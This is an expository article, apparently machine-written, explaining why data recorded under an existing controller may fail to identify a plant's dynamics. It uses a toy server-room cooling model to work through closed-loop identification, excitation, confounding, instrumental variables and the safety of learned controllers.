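# Can data gathered under existing operators support safe control by learned models?

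## What is in a plant's operating records, and what does a learned controller need from them?

Learning-based control uses recorded data to decide how to run a physical system. It combines machine learning with control theory, the older engineering discipline of regulating reactors, aircraft or cooling equipment by measuring what they do and adjusting them in response. Engineers have fitted mathematical models to such measurements for decades, a practice called system identification, but the datasets and models are now larger. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the combination has grown over ten years from a research interest into a practical approach for many real systems.

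Factories, power plants, data centres and hospitals often have years of operating data, nearly all of it recorded while a person or a control system was running the plant, usually quite well. A new controller trained on this data will at some point act differently from its predecessor, since otherwise there would be little reason to install it. Whether it can do so safely depends on what the data contains, and a long record can contain less information than its length suggests.

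### A server room and its operator

Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a reactor, a fusion plasma or a data center. In a data center, chilled water arrives from outside, and air handling units blow the servers' hot exhaust air across the cold pipes and back into the aisles from which the servers draw their air. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google, 2018) sorts the quantities in such a room into three groups. The state is what one wants to predict and regulate, such as aisle temperatures and air pressures. The actions are what the controller can set, here the fan speed and valve opening of each air handling unit. Disturbances, such as the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water, affect the room, but the controller cannot set them.

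A plant's operating records are stored rows of measurements and actions. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a row for one room typically has about 80 numbers for the state and, if the room has 11 cooling units, 22 for the action. A new reading is taken every two to five minutes. At five-minute intervals, a year of records has about 105,000 rows.

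The same terms apply in other industries. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemical reactor, where the state might be a temperature and a concentration, and the action a coolant flow. Because of disturbances, the same action in the same state does not always have the same result. In the paper's toy version, a high coolant flow lowers the temperature nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

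A policy is a rule that maps measurements to actions. The incumbent controller is whoever or whatever supplied the policy while the sensors were recording, whether people, conventional software or both. In server rooms it is commonly a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a short formula that reacts to the present error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) describes it as purely feedback-based and non-predictive. Staff tune these formulas by hand and, according to Zhan and colleagues, run them conservatively to prevent overheating, so human judgement shapes the records even when software controls the fans.

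Either way the plant runs in closed loop. The temperature determines the fan speed, and the fan speed then changes the temperature, so each is both a cause and an effect of the other in the data. Data would be easier to interpret if the plant ran in open loop, where someone chooses the actions without regard to the measurements, but many plants do not allow this. *A Dual System-Level Parameterization for Identification from Closed-Loop Data* (2023) names operating limits and instability in the absence of control as obstacles.

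### A plant small enough to check by hand

One equation is enough to show most of the difficulties. Shrink the room to a single temperature and a single fan setting:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

- x(t) is the state at time step t, in degrees above the target temperature. A negative x means that the room is too cold.
- u(t) is the action, the departure of the fans from their usual speed. A positive u means slower fans, so it warms the room, and a negative u means faster fans.
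- w(t) is the disturbance, in degrees: whatever else pushes the temperature up or down during the step.
- a is the fraction of today's deviation that would still be there one step later if nobody touched the fans. Its true value is 1.1.
- b is the effect of one unit of action on the next temperature. Its true value is 0.5.

The operator always follows the policy u = -0.8x. When the room is one degree too warm, the operator speeds up the fans by 0.8 units.

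Because a is larger than 1, any deviation in the room's temperature grows if nothing corrects it. A deviation of one degree becomes 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.33. It doubles in a little over seven steps and passes ten degrees at the twenty-fifth, which at five minutes a step is about two hours. This growth has a partly physical basis. The survey *Power Management Techniques for Data Centers* (2014) describes a loop in which hotter processors give off more heat, which makes them hotter still. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) attributes the extra power to leakage currents that rise with chip temperature. But the real effect is mild. In that paper's model of a liquid-cooled data centre in Hong Kong, total energy use, including the extra server power, is lowest with coolant at 31 °C. The value 1.1 is therefore an exaggeration. The equation is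 also unrealistic because it makes a room that starts too cold grow ever colder.

When the operator applies u = -0.8x, the next deviation is 1.1x - 0.4x = 0.7x, plus the disturbance. Without disturbances, each step removes 30 per cent of the deviation, so one degree shrinks to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. If no disturbance exceeds 0.6 degrees, a room that starts within two degrees of its target stays within two degrees, because 0.7 × 2 + 0.6 = 2. Stability here means that deviations die out when there are no disturbances, and that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations.

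The operating envelope is the set of states and actions that the incumbent visited. In this room it covers temperatures from two degrees too cold to two degrees too warm, each paired with exactly one fan setting. On a graph of u against x, the envelope is a line segment.

### From a model to an action

A learned dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. For the small room, learning means estimating a and b. The usual method is least squares, which picks the pair that minimizes the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded temperatures. Larger models, including neural networks, typically minimize the same kind of error over many more parameters.

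A model needs a procedure to turn its predictions into actions, and a widely used one is model predictive control (MPC). The controller uses the model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over a short horizon. *The Prediction-to-Decision Gap* (Liu and Jansson, 2026) stresses that the controller then applies only the first action, measures the plant again and makes a new plan.

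In one round for the small room, the room is one degree too warm, the horizon is two steps, and both numbers in the model are correct. The planner minimizes the sum of the squared temperature errors after each step plus a quarter of each squared action, so fan use is penalized.

| Plan | Action now | Action next | Error after one step | Error after two steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the fans alone | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.67 |
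| Operator's rule | -0.80 | -0.56 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Best plan | -1.36 | -0.46 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The controller applies -1.36 and discards the rest of the plan. Suppose a burst of computing then adds 0.3 degrees. The error is now 0.72 instead of 0.42, so the new plan starts with -0.98, where the old plan had -0.46 for that step. MPC corrects for disturbances and small model errors by planning again at every step. Full-size versions work the same way. Lazic and colleagues solved for about 1,200 fan and valve settings every 30 seconds and used only those for the first step.

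Whenever the room was one degree too warm, the operator's action was -0.8, so the log doesn't show what an action of -1.36 would do at that temperature. The only evidence that the plan using -1.36 is better is the model's prediction.

### Three gaps in the records

Some of the missing information is about conditions inside the envelope, where the plant operated every day. The temperature and the fans both varied, but the fans never varied independently of the temperature. Lazic and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. Their existing controllers held the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model fitted to those records could learn the offset without learning what the fans and valves do. In the small room, no number of rows will separate a from b.

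The records lack excitation, which is variation in the actions that does not merely follow from the measurements. An operator who nudged the fans up or down on the toss of a coin would supply it. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) recounts that the traditional practice was to drive the plant with a known signal and measure the response. The aim is to obtain informative data, on which no two different models in the chosen set make identical predictions. Somebody who already knows from physics that b is 0.5 has fewer models to tell apart, and so needs less from the data. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) sets out a body of theory that starts from this idea and works with the set of all systems that could have generated the same data. If several systems remain, they may respond very differently to an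 untried action. *Informativity for Data-driven Prediction* (2026) gives a numerical example of such a difference and warns that it could lead to unsafe behaviour in control.

A plant's log also contains no direct evidence about conditions the plant never reached, such as the small room being six degrees too warm. The linear equation still gives predictions there, because a line fitted near zero can be extended indefinitely, but real fans have a top speed and real servers shut themselves down. Data constrain a model within the sampled regions, as Schoellig and colleagues put it, and beyond them the model depends on the structure that its designer assumed. For commercial server rooms, Zhan and colleagues call the coverage of historical data quite narrow because conventional controllers produced it.

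Coverage describes how well the records include the states and actions that a new policy would visit, so the same log can cover one policy well and another badly. A program that copies the operator's rule will produce only combinations of state and action that are already in the log, provided the disturbances stay as they were. The planner in the table starts with an action that the log doesn't contain at that temperature, even though the temperature itself is ordinary.

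The last gap in the records is the operator's reasons for acting, when nobody wrote them down. Suppose that on some mornings the operator hears from a colleague that a large computing job starts at nine, and departs from the rule by speeding up the fans at 8:45. The log shows faster fans followed by a hotter room. A model fitted to enough such mornings may predict that faster fans heat the room, or at least underestimate how much they cool it. Statisticians call this confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. It can be mistaken for excitation because the fan speed did vary independently of the recorded temperature, as one would want, but the computing job that prompted the change also heated the room.

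Another year of logging may include a rare heatwave and so widen the range of conditions in the records. But it will not add a row in which the operator tried a different fan speed for no reason, or recover what the colleague said.

### Three meanings of "safe control"

In control theory, safety means keeping the plant within its limits at all future times. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a plant can be within its limits now even though no control action can keep it there. In the small room, suppose the fans can speed up by at most 2 units and the servers fail at 12 degrees above target. At 11 degrees above target, the room is still within the limit, but full cooling removes only 1 degree per step while the runaway adds 1.1 at first. The temperature therefore rises to 11.1, then 11.21, and passes 12 at the eighth step. The true safety boundary is 10 degrees above target, and finding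 it requires both a and b.

When people ask whether a learned controller is safe, though, they may be asking for quite different things, and the answer differs for each.

The least demanding requirement is that the controller do no worse than the existing operator. For this, the records alone can supply most of what is needed. Dividing u by x in a row of the small room's log gives -0.8, and a controller using that rule reduces the error by the same 30 per cent per step. This requires no knowledge of a or b. The copy can do worse, however, when the operator acted for a reason that the log doesn't record. If it does not receive the information from the telephone call about the nine o'clock job, it will leave the fans where they are, and the room will get hotter than it did under the operator.

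Improving on the existing operator under familiar conditions requires more information. Suppose the policy is u = -kx, where k measures how strongly the controller reacts. The room is stable for any k between 0.2 and 4.2, and without disturbances k = 2.2 would remove the whole error in one step. The operator's k = 0.8 is safe but slow, so a learned controller could improve on it. With k = 4.5, however, the error is multiplied by -1.15 at each step, and the room swings between too warm and too cold by a growing margin. This can happen at temperatures the operator saw every day. Locating the upper limit of 4.2 requires knowing how the fans affect the temperature, and that knowledge has to come from excitation in the data or from another source.

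The hardest requirement is for the controller to handle conditions nobody recorded, such as a failed chiller or a new generation of servers that runs twice as hot. The values of a and b may change under those conditions, and even a perfect model of the old room would then be wrong. Records from ordinary operation are not enough for this case, so someone has to add physical knowledge, run new tests, or provide a fallback that works without the model.

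## Why can years of records fail to reveal what an action does?

To improve on the operator of the small room, even at everyday temperatures, an engineer needs to know b, the effect of the fans on the next temperature. The fans and the temperature both moved at nearly every step of the log, so it seems that a long enough log should settle the value of b. One substitution shows why it can't. The room follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), and the operator always sets u(t) = -0.8x(t), so

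x(t+1) = (a - 0.8b) x(t) + w(t)

With the true values, a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, the bracket equals 0.7. Least squares will find this value, and more rows will make the estimate more precise. But a and b affect the log only through the bracket, so for any number b', the pair (0.7 + 0.8b', b') fits exactly as well as the true pair.

If b' = 0.1, the false pair is (0.78, 0.1). When the room is one degree too warm and the fans are at -0.8, the true pair predicts 1.1 - 0.4 = 0.7 and the false pair predicts 0.78 - 0.08 = 0.7. When the room is two degrees too cold and the fans are at 1.6, both predict -1.4. The two models make the same error in every row, however many rows the log has. Holding back some rows as a test set, the usual check in machine learning, doesn't expose the false pair either, because the operator followed the same rule on those days.

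Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, derived this result for any first-order plant under a proportional controller, whose action is a fixed multiple of the present error. They pointed out that knowing the multiple does not help. The derivation above used the operator's multiple, 0.8, and still ended with one equation for two unknowns. Knowledge about the plant does help. If b is known from physics to be 0.5, then a must be 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

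### A perfect fit and an unstable room

The tied models make the same predictions under the operator's rule and different predictions under every other rule. Suppose an engineer wants a controller u = -kx, with gain k, that removes the whole deviation in one step. According to the fitted model, the deviation after one step is a' - b'k, which is zero when k = a'/b'. Each model in the table fits the log perfectly and predicts a deviation of zero with the gain chosen this way. The last column shows the result of applying that gain to the true room.

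| Fitted model (a', b') | Gain k = a'/b' | True deviation one step after a deviation of 1 degree |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.5) | 2.2 | 0 |
| (2.3, 2) | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| (0.9, 0.25) | 3.6 | -0.70 |
| (0.78, 0.1) | 7.8 | -2.80 |
| (0.3, -0.5) | -0.6 | 1.40 |

The pair (0.78, 0.1) understates the power of the fans, so the controller overuses them. In the true room the multiplier is 1.1 - 0.5 × 7.8 = -2.8. A 0.1-degree deviation becomes -0.28, then 0.78, then -2.2, then 6.1 within 20 minutes. The pair (0.3, -0.5) has the wrong sign for b, so its controller slows the fans when the room is warm. With this one-step design, any nonzero b' between about -1.17 and 0.21 makes the room unstable.

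The damage also depends on the objective the engineer chooses. The planner in the previous section penalized fan use. With the pair (0.78, 0.1), it would apply only -0.47 when the room is one degree too warm, because the model treats the fans as too weak to justify much use. The true deviation would then shrink to 0.87, which is stable but slower than the operator's 0.7. The same wrong model can therefore make the temperature run away under one objective and recover slowly under another, and an engineer could not foresee either result from the log.

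### What breaks the tie

Subtracting the false pair from the true one gives (0.32, 0.4), so their predictions differ by 0.32x + 0.4u, which is 0.4 times (0.8x + u). The operator's rule sets 0.8x + u to zero, so the predictions match whenever the operator follows it. Tied models always differ by a multiple of the expression that the controller's rule sets to zero, so a log can be used to tell them apart only if it contains moments when that rule did not hold.

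Changing the target temperature creates such moments. If the operator aims for r degrees above the old target, the rule becomes u = -0.8(x - r), and the next temperature is 0.7x + 0.4r. The false model predicts 0.7x + 0.08r, so when the target rises by one degree, its prediction for the next step is 0.32 degrees too low. The new target must not depend on the heat load, or the effects of the two will get mixed up.

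A second operator with a different habit also breaks the tie. Suppose the night shift uses a gain of 0.6. Its rows show a multiplier of 1.1 - 0.3 = 0.8, and there are now two equations:

a - 0.8b = 0.7

a - 0.6b = 0.8

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.2b = 0.1, so b = 0.5 and a = 1.1. A longer log now makes these estimates more precise. If the disturbances are independent from step to step, a thousand rows under each gain leave a standard error of about 0.15 on b. A year of rows recorded every five minutes, split evenly between the shifts, reduces it to about 0.02.

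Gustavsson and his co-authors showed that when nobody adds an outside signal, the number of different linear rules a plant needs is at least one plus the number of actions divided by the number of measurements. A plant with one action and one measurement needs two rules, and a plant with three actions and one measurement needs four. Two rules could be enough for the server room, with its 22 actions and about 80 measurements, but they would have to differ in all 22 actions independently, so two shifts that differ only in how they handle a single fan would not be enough.

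This method assumes that the room behaves the same way during both shifts. If a falls to 1.05 on cool nights, the multiplier in the night rows is 0.75, and the same subtraction gives b = 0.25, half the true value.

One operator who responds nonlinearly can provide the same information as two operators. If the operator ignores deviations smaller than half a degree, the rows for those deviations have u = 0, and their multiplier is a itself, 1.1. The multiplier for larger deviations is still 0.7, so b can be calculated. This works only if the plant is known to be linear. If the model allows the room to behave differently at small and large deviations, the difference between 1.1 and 0.7 may come from the room rather than the fans, and the fans' effect at large deviations is again unknown.

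An operator who responds late also leaves a more useful log than one who responds to the current reading. If the operator works from the previous reading, then u(t) = -0.8x(t-1), and the room follows x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) - 0.4x(t-1) + w(t). The two temperatures vary separately, so a regression recovers 1.1 for a and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for b. A delay between the fans and the thermometer has a similar effect. In *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, Shardt and Huang cite earlier findings that records with a constant target were usable only if the delay was long enough or the sampling fast enough. Fast sampling helps because a ten-minute delay spans two rows in a five-minute log but ten rows in a one-minute log.

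Finally, the controller can have a memory, such as the accumulated error in a PID controller. If S is the sum of all earlier deviations and the rule is u = -0.8x - 0.1S, the next temperature is 0.7x - 0.05S, plus the disturbance. When the room is one degree too warm on two mornings, one after a hot night and the other after a cold one, the fans run at different speeds. Dividing the coefficients of S, 0.05 by 0.1, gives b = 0.5. Ordinary disturbances supplied all the variation without anyone running an experiment.

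### Identifiable models and informative data

The general method behind these calculations is prediction-error identification. The engineer chooses a family of models, uses each one to predict every measurement one step ahead, and keeps the model with the smallest mean squared error. For the answer to be unique, both the family and the data must meet certain conditions, which Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković treat separately in *Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification*.

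The family must be identifiable, which means that no two parameter values give the same model. The small room's equation is identifiable. For example, the pairs (1.1, 0.5) and (0.78, 0.1) give different models, and leaving the fans alone for one step would reveal the difference. The equation x(t+1) = a x(t) + b c u(t) would not be identifiable, because only the product of b and c affects x, so no experiment could determine b and c separately.

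The data must be informative, meaning that the engineer can use them to distinguish between the models in the chosen family, and the operator's log does not meet this requirement. Whether data are informative depends on the family, so the same log can be informative for a simple model and uninformative for a more flexible one.

Both requirements come together in the information matrix, which measures how sharply the prediction error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. In the small room the prediction is ax + bu, so changing a shifts it in proportion to x and changing b shifts it in proportion to u. With V for the mean of x² and σ² for the variance of the disturbance, the matrix under the operator's rule is

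| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | V/σ² | -0.8V/σ² |
| b | -0.8V/σ² | 0.64V/σ² |

The determinant of this matrix is (0.64V² - 0.64V²)/σ⁴ = 0, so the matrix has no inverse. For a long log of N rows, the variances of the estimates come from dividing that inverse by N, so they are not finite for any N. If a rises by 0.8 for every unit that b rises, the prediction error doesn't change.

If the operator adds a random nudge with variance s² to every action, the determinant becomes Vs²/σ⁴ and the variance of the estimate of b becomes σ²/(N s²). Each row therefore adds precision only in proportion to the independent variation in its action. Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) calculate such nudges in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification with Output Perturbation Limits*, keeping the disturbance to the plant's output within limits set by the user.

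Larger models need more varied nudges. If the fans stay at one constant setting, the last action always equals the one before it, so no regression can separate their effects. A signal is persistently exciting of order n if no weighted sum of n successive values, with fixed weights that are not all zero, is always zero. A constant signal has order 1. A sine wave has order 2, because any three successive values obey a fixed linear relation, and each added sine wave at a new frequency raises the order by 2.

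In *Identification and the information matrix*, Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues prove the minimum variety an input needs for the data to identify a model. One family they study is the ARX model, which predicts the next measurement as a weighted sum of recent measurements and recent actions. In open loop, an ARX model with n past actions needs an input of order n and no more.

### How much memory the controller needs

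Engineers in the 1970s disagreed about whether closed-loop data were usable. In *Identification of processes in closed loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977) attributed the confusion to the failure of certain common methods. In an example from their 1976 symposium paper, correlation or spectral analysis, which compares the input and output signals directly, returns the inverse of the controller's rule. In the small-room example, that would be x = -1.25u, as if fast fans caused the heat. Prediction-error methods avoid this mistake because they assume that the action comes before its effect. The 1977 paper showed that these methods give correct estimates in several feedback arrangements, and that feedback need not make the estimates less accurate.

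Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, had determined which arrangements work for plants with one action and one measurement. Their conditions are necessary and sufficient when the feedback is linear, constant over time and free of noise, and nobody injects an outside signal.

In many plants the feedback is noisy. In *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, Anderson and Gevers (1982) considered feedback whose rule is unknown, such as a manual operator's. One method they studied models measurements and actions together as the output of a single system driven by random noise, and works out the plant from that joint model. The method needs the feedback path to have some noise of its own. An operator who sometimes sets the fans slightly too high through inattention would supply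 this noise, but one who follows u = -0.8x exactly would not. The result would be biased if the operator's departures from the rule responded to unrecorded heat in ways the model ignores.

For noise-free feedback, Gevers and his co-authors later put the condition in a form that is easy to apply. Let the model use n_a past measurements and n_b past actions. Let the controller use n_x earlier measurements besides the present one, and n_y of its own earlier actions. Apart from exceptional parameter values, the disturbances alone make the data informative if and only if

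max(n_x - n_a, n_y - n_b) ≥ 0

If the controller has too little memory, someone has to add an outside signal, for example by varying the target. The signal's order must be at least the smaller of n_a - n_x and n_b - n_y, so a higher-order signal makes up exactly for the missing memory. The table applies this rule to three common controllers and to ARX models that use equal numbers of past measurements and actions. A PI controller is a PID controller without the rate-of-change term.

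| Order of outside excitation needed | Model with 1 past step | Model with 2 past steps | Model with 3 past steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional controller, such as the operator | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PI controller | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| PID controller | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The small room under its operator is in the top left cell and needs excitation of order 1. Even a constant shift of the target provides this, assuming the disturbances average zero. If the room also has a constant heat load of unknown size, that load could explain the shift in temperature equally well, so the target has to move more than once.

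The answer also depends on where the disturbance enters. In another family, output-error models, the disturbance is purely measurement error and doesn't affect the actual temperature. Gevers and his co-authors confirm that for this family, any controller that reacts at all yields informative data. A false reading makes the controller change the fans for no physical reason, which amounts to a small experiment. This result doesn't apply to the small room, because its disturbances are real heat.

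### Plants with several actions

Real plants have many actions and many measurements, and for these plants people continued to believe in a stricter requirement. The results of the 1970s seemed to show that every target in the plant needed an independent test signal. A leading expert put this view to Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, but their 2007 paper, *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (MIMO stands for multiple inputs and multiple outputs), showed that a signal on every target isn't required.

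Noise alone leads to the correct model if the controller's smallest observability index is larger than the largest row degree of the difference between two models' predictions, provided that the family of models is identifiable and contains the true plant. The observability index is roughly the number of past steps that the controller's simplest channel remembers. The row degree is roughly the number of past steps over which two models in the family can disagree.

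How far back a controller's rule reaches affects whether its records can distinguish two models. Two models fit the records equally well only if the difference between their predictions is a multiple of the rule, possibly combining the rule at several time steps. Any nonzero multiple reaches at least as far back as the rule itself. If the rule uses older measurements than the models can disagree about, the multiple must therefore be zero, and the models are the same. In the small room, one-step models can disagree only about the effects of the present temperature and action. The operator's rule reaches no further back than that, so different models may fit the records equally well. A PI controller's rule reaches back one step, which is enough to rule this out.

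Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in a journal version with the same title, added a converse: if even the controller's largest index is below the model's number, the data don't single out one model. The theorem doesn't cover the cases between these two.

Getting an accurate estimate from noise alone may take a very long time, so the paper also examines which targets are worth varying. In a factory it might be acceptable to vary the production rate but not the product quality. The paper reports simulations of a plant with two actions and two measurements under a PI controller, in which only one of the two targets varied. The signal was designed to keep the sum of the variances of the six estimated parameters, multiplied by the number of samples (1,000), at or below 1. Over 500 simulated experiments the total came to 1.047, so varying one target was enough to get close to the intended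 accuracy. The small excess arose because the design formula is exact only for very long records.

### Why flexible models make it harder

A neural network that predicts the next temperature from x and u can represent almost any function f(x, u). The operator's log contains only points on the line u = -0.8x, so it determines f only along that line. Adding any multiple of (u + 0.8x), or of its square, to f doesn't change the fit. The log therefore leaves a whole function undetermined, rather than the single number it left undetermined in the linear model.

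Training still returns only one of the tied models, and which one depends on the training method instead of the room. In the linear model, weight decay, a common technique that adds a small penalty on large parameters, selects the tied pair closest to zero, about (0.43, -0.34). Gradient descent started from zero selects the same pair. This pair gives the effect of the fans the wrong sign, so the one-step controller based on it slows the fans in a warm room and multiplies each deviation by about 1.7.

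Networks for real plants often take a window of past measurements and actions as input, and every extra step in that window raises the requirement in the table above. Even a linear model with ten past steps, trained on records from a PID controller, would need outside excitation of order 8, or four sine waves. Gevers and his co-authors showed this effect in a simulation with 100,000 samples, a simple controller and a constant target. The data determined all four parameters of a model that matched the plant. When they fitted a six-parameter model to the same plant under the same conditions, the information matrix could not be inverted. It became invertible when they replaced the constant target with a sine wave.

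Choosing a small model for this reason is also risky, because the engineer can't confirm from the log that the model is large enough. In the earlier example of the operator who works from the previous reading, a one-step model recovers b = 0.5 from the log. But the equation x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) - 0.32x(t-1) + 0.1u(t) fits the same log equally well, with a b of only 0.1. Gustavsson and his co-authors pointed out in 1976 that engineers can't tell from the data after the experiment whether the plant was identifiable, so they need to know in advance how far back past values still affect it.

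According to the 2009 paper by Bazanella and his co-authors, the strict criterion of the 1970s required success for every model structure that contains the true plant, including structures of unlimited size. They considered this unnecessarily strong because in practice users always limit the order of their models. But a user of a large neural network may set that limit so high that it offers little protection, which makes the strict criterion look more relevant.

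Some recent methods restrict the network instead. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) searches only among models that the existing controller would keep stable, since the real plant was stable under that controller. This excludes many absurd models, but it doesn't identify the correct pair in the small room, where every tied pair gives the same stable multiplier of 0.7 under the operator. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar restriction and adds a random excitation signal, which the user designs to make the actions informative.

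### A heat exchanger with a constant target

Physical knowledge can replace excitation, but only for estimating quantities that the physics leaves undetermined. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* studies a heat exchanger, in which a hot stream warms a cold one. Deposits build up on the surface between the streams and reduce the heat transfer coefficient, the amount of heat that passes through per degree of temperature difference. The controller compensates by making the hot stream hotter, which masks the decline. The controller's target is constant and its gain is unknown.

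The paper shows that such records can't identify the complete system. They can identify the heat transfer coefficient, even as it drifts, if the engineer already knows the flow rates, volumes, surface area and heat capacities. The proof covers a proportional controller, and the question remains open for other types.

They then trained two kinds of neural network on 1,800 simulated data points. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) predicts the temperatures directly, and its training penalizes predictions that violate the heat equations. Their alternative, Per-PINN, builds the equations in and uses the network only to estimate the unknown coefficient.

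| Prediction error | PINN | Per-PINN |
|---|---|---|
| New data from the same closed loop | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Open-loop data | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Hot and cold streams switched | 45.68 | 0.12 |

The PINN was the more accurate of the two models on data from the familiar closed loop. An engineer who judged by that test alone would have chosen the model that did worse as soon as the controller was disconnected. The last row is a harsher test because switching the streams also takes the exchanger far outside its recorded conditions.

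During the search for a good PINN, the authors trained one network design twice from different random starting points. One version learned the coefficient, while the other predicted both outlet temperatures correctly without learning it. The authors had proved that the data identify the coefficient when the physics holds exactly, so missing information can't fully explain the failure. PINN training penalizes departures from the physics but can accept them in exchange for a better fit, which allows some models that exact equations would exclude. Per-PINN doesn't allow this tradeoff, but its simulated data came from the same equations that were built into it, an advantage it wouldn't have with a real plant.

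## How can feedback and unrecorded reasons make a good-fitting model wrong?

Records can also single out a model that is wrong, even if its estimates settle down as the log grows. In the log from the small room's two shifts, for example, the day operator used a gain of 0.8 and the night operator 0.6, and comparing their rows gave the correct b = 0.5. That calculation assumed that disturbances are independent from one step to the next. But real heat loads carry over between steps, because a computing job that heats the room now will probably still be running in five minutes.

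Suppose that half of each disturbance carries over to the next step, with fresh random heat on top. If the true multiplier is m, a regression of each temperature on the previous one now gives (m + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5m) in a long log. The day rows give 0.889 instead of 0.7, and the night rows give 0.929 instead of 0.8. The two equations become

a - 0.8b = 0.889

a - 0.6b = 0.929

and their solution is b = 0.20 and a = 1.05. More rows only make these wrong values more precise. A one-step controller based on them has a gain of about 5.3, which multiplies each deviation in the true room by about -1.5, so the temperature runs away.

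The error comes from the feedback. The operator speeds up the fans after a burst of heat has warmed the room, while part of the burst is still there. Fast fans therefore coincide with continuing heat, and least squares underestimates how much they cool the room. If one operator had kept to a single rule and added random changes to the fan speed by tossing a coin, the same regression would have correctly estimated b as 0.5, because the coin tosses are unrelated to the heat, though its estimate of a would still have been wrong.

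### What direct fitting needs

The regression above is a case of direct identification, in which the engineer fits a model to the recorded actions and measurements as if there were no feedback. Enqvist's lecture course *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives two conditions under which direct prediction-error fitting finds the true plant despite feedback. The data must be informative, and the model must be flexible enough to describe both the plant and the noise, meaning how disturbances develop over time.

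The two-shift log meets the first condition, but the one-step model fails the second. Allowing one more past step repairs it. With enough rows, least squares then finds

x(t+1) = 1.6x(t) - 0.55x(t-1) + 0.5u(t) - 0.25u(t-1)

where the coefficient of the present action is the true b. The two older terms work out what the last disturbance was, and so how much of it remains.

An engineer could have noticed this problem in the log. In the day rows, the one-step model's successive errors have a correlation of 0.31, whereas independent disturbances would give zero. The longer model's mean squared error is also 12 per cent lower in those rows. A neural network trained on one-step errors can have the same problem if its input window is too short to predict the disturbance.

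Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) demonstrates the effect with 10,000 samples from a simulated loop. An output-error model, which treats the noise as pure measurement error, differs greatly from the true system even though the part describing the plant has the right size. A Box-Jenkins model, which adds a separate noise model, comes very close to the true system. According to the text, such difficulties are why engineers don't always use data from normal operation for modelling.

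Enqvist also gives a formula for the bias. At each frequency, the squared bias in the plant model is the product of three factors:

- the variance of the random noise divided by the power of the action signal
- the share of the action signal's power that comes from feedback
- the squared error of the noise model

The bias is therefore small if any one factor is small enough and the others are moderate. A poor noise model thus does less harm in a plant whose operators often change settings for outside reasons. Ljung and Forssell studied the same bias in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (1999) and showed how to set up the noise model to avoid it.

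A very long ARX model can approximate any linear plant and its noise, but long models need more excitation. In the Linköping exercise, models that used 50 or more past measurements were noisy until students reduced them to smaller ones.

Spectral analysis compares the two signals frequency by frequency and has no noise model that could be improved. In closed loop, it converges to a weighted average of the plant's true response and the inverse of the controller's rule. The true response is weighted by the power of the target signal, and the inverse by the power of the disturbances that the controller passes on to the actions. When the target is constant, only the inverse remains, as in the 1976 example by Gustavsson and colleagues. In the Linköping exercise, the method produced a false peak with a narrow confidence interval, because such an interval reflects random scatter and not bias.

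### Using changes in the target

Engineers don't need a noise model if something outside the loop changed the actions and was logged. Suppose the operator of the small room tosses a coin at every step and, on heads, aims one degree higher. The rule is u = -0.8(x - r), where r is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Rows with heads and rows with tails start at the same temperature on average, because the coin can't affect the past. On average, the heads rows have a fan setting 0.8 units higher and a next temperature 0.4 degrees higher. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives b = 0.5.

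The calculation works however long the disturbances last, because heat bursts are equally common after heads and tails. The engineer can find a in the same way, using the previous step's coin. The present temperature is 0.4 degrees higher on average if that coin came up heads than if it came up tails. The next temperature, minus the fans' contribution, is 0.44 degrees higher, so a = 0.44/0.4 = 1.1.

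Statisticians call the coin an instrumental variable, or instrument. An instrument changes the action, has no connection with the disturbances, and affects the outcome only through the action. Comparing outcomes across its values isolates the part of the action that the disturbances did not cause. A target that staff raise on cool days would not be a valid instrument, because the weather also affects the room. Engineers often use past actions as instruments in open-loop work, but under feedback, past actions depend on past disturbances. The manual for NI's *LabVIEW Control Design and Simulation Module* warns that instrumental-variable methods meant for open loop can give an incorrect model on closed-loop data.

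In *Closed-loop identification revisited*, Forssell and Ljung (1999) brought the common methods into one framework and compared their statistical properties. The methods fall into direct, indirect and joint input-output approaches. In the coin example, an engineer using the indirect approach measures only the temperature's 0.4-degree response and takes the 0.8 from the controller's documentation. An engineer using the joint approach measures both responses.

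| | Direct | Indirect | Joint input-output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary records | Actions and measurements | Measurements and targets | Actions, measurements and, in most versions, targets |
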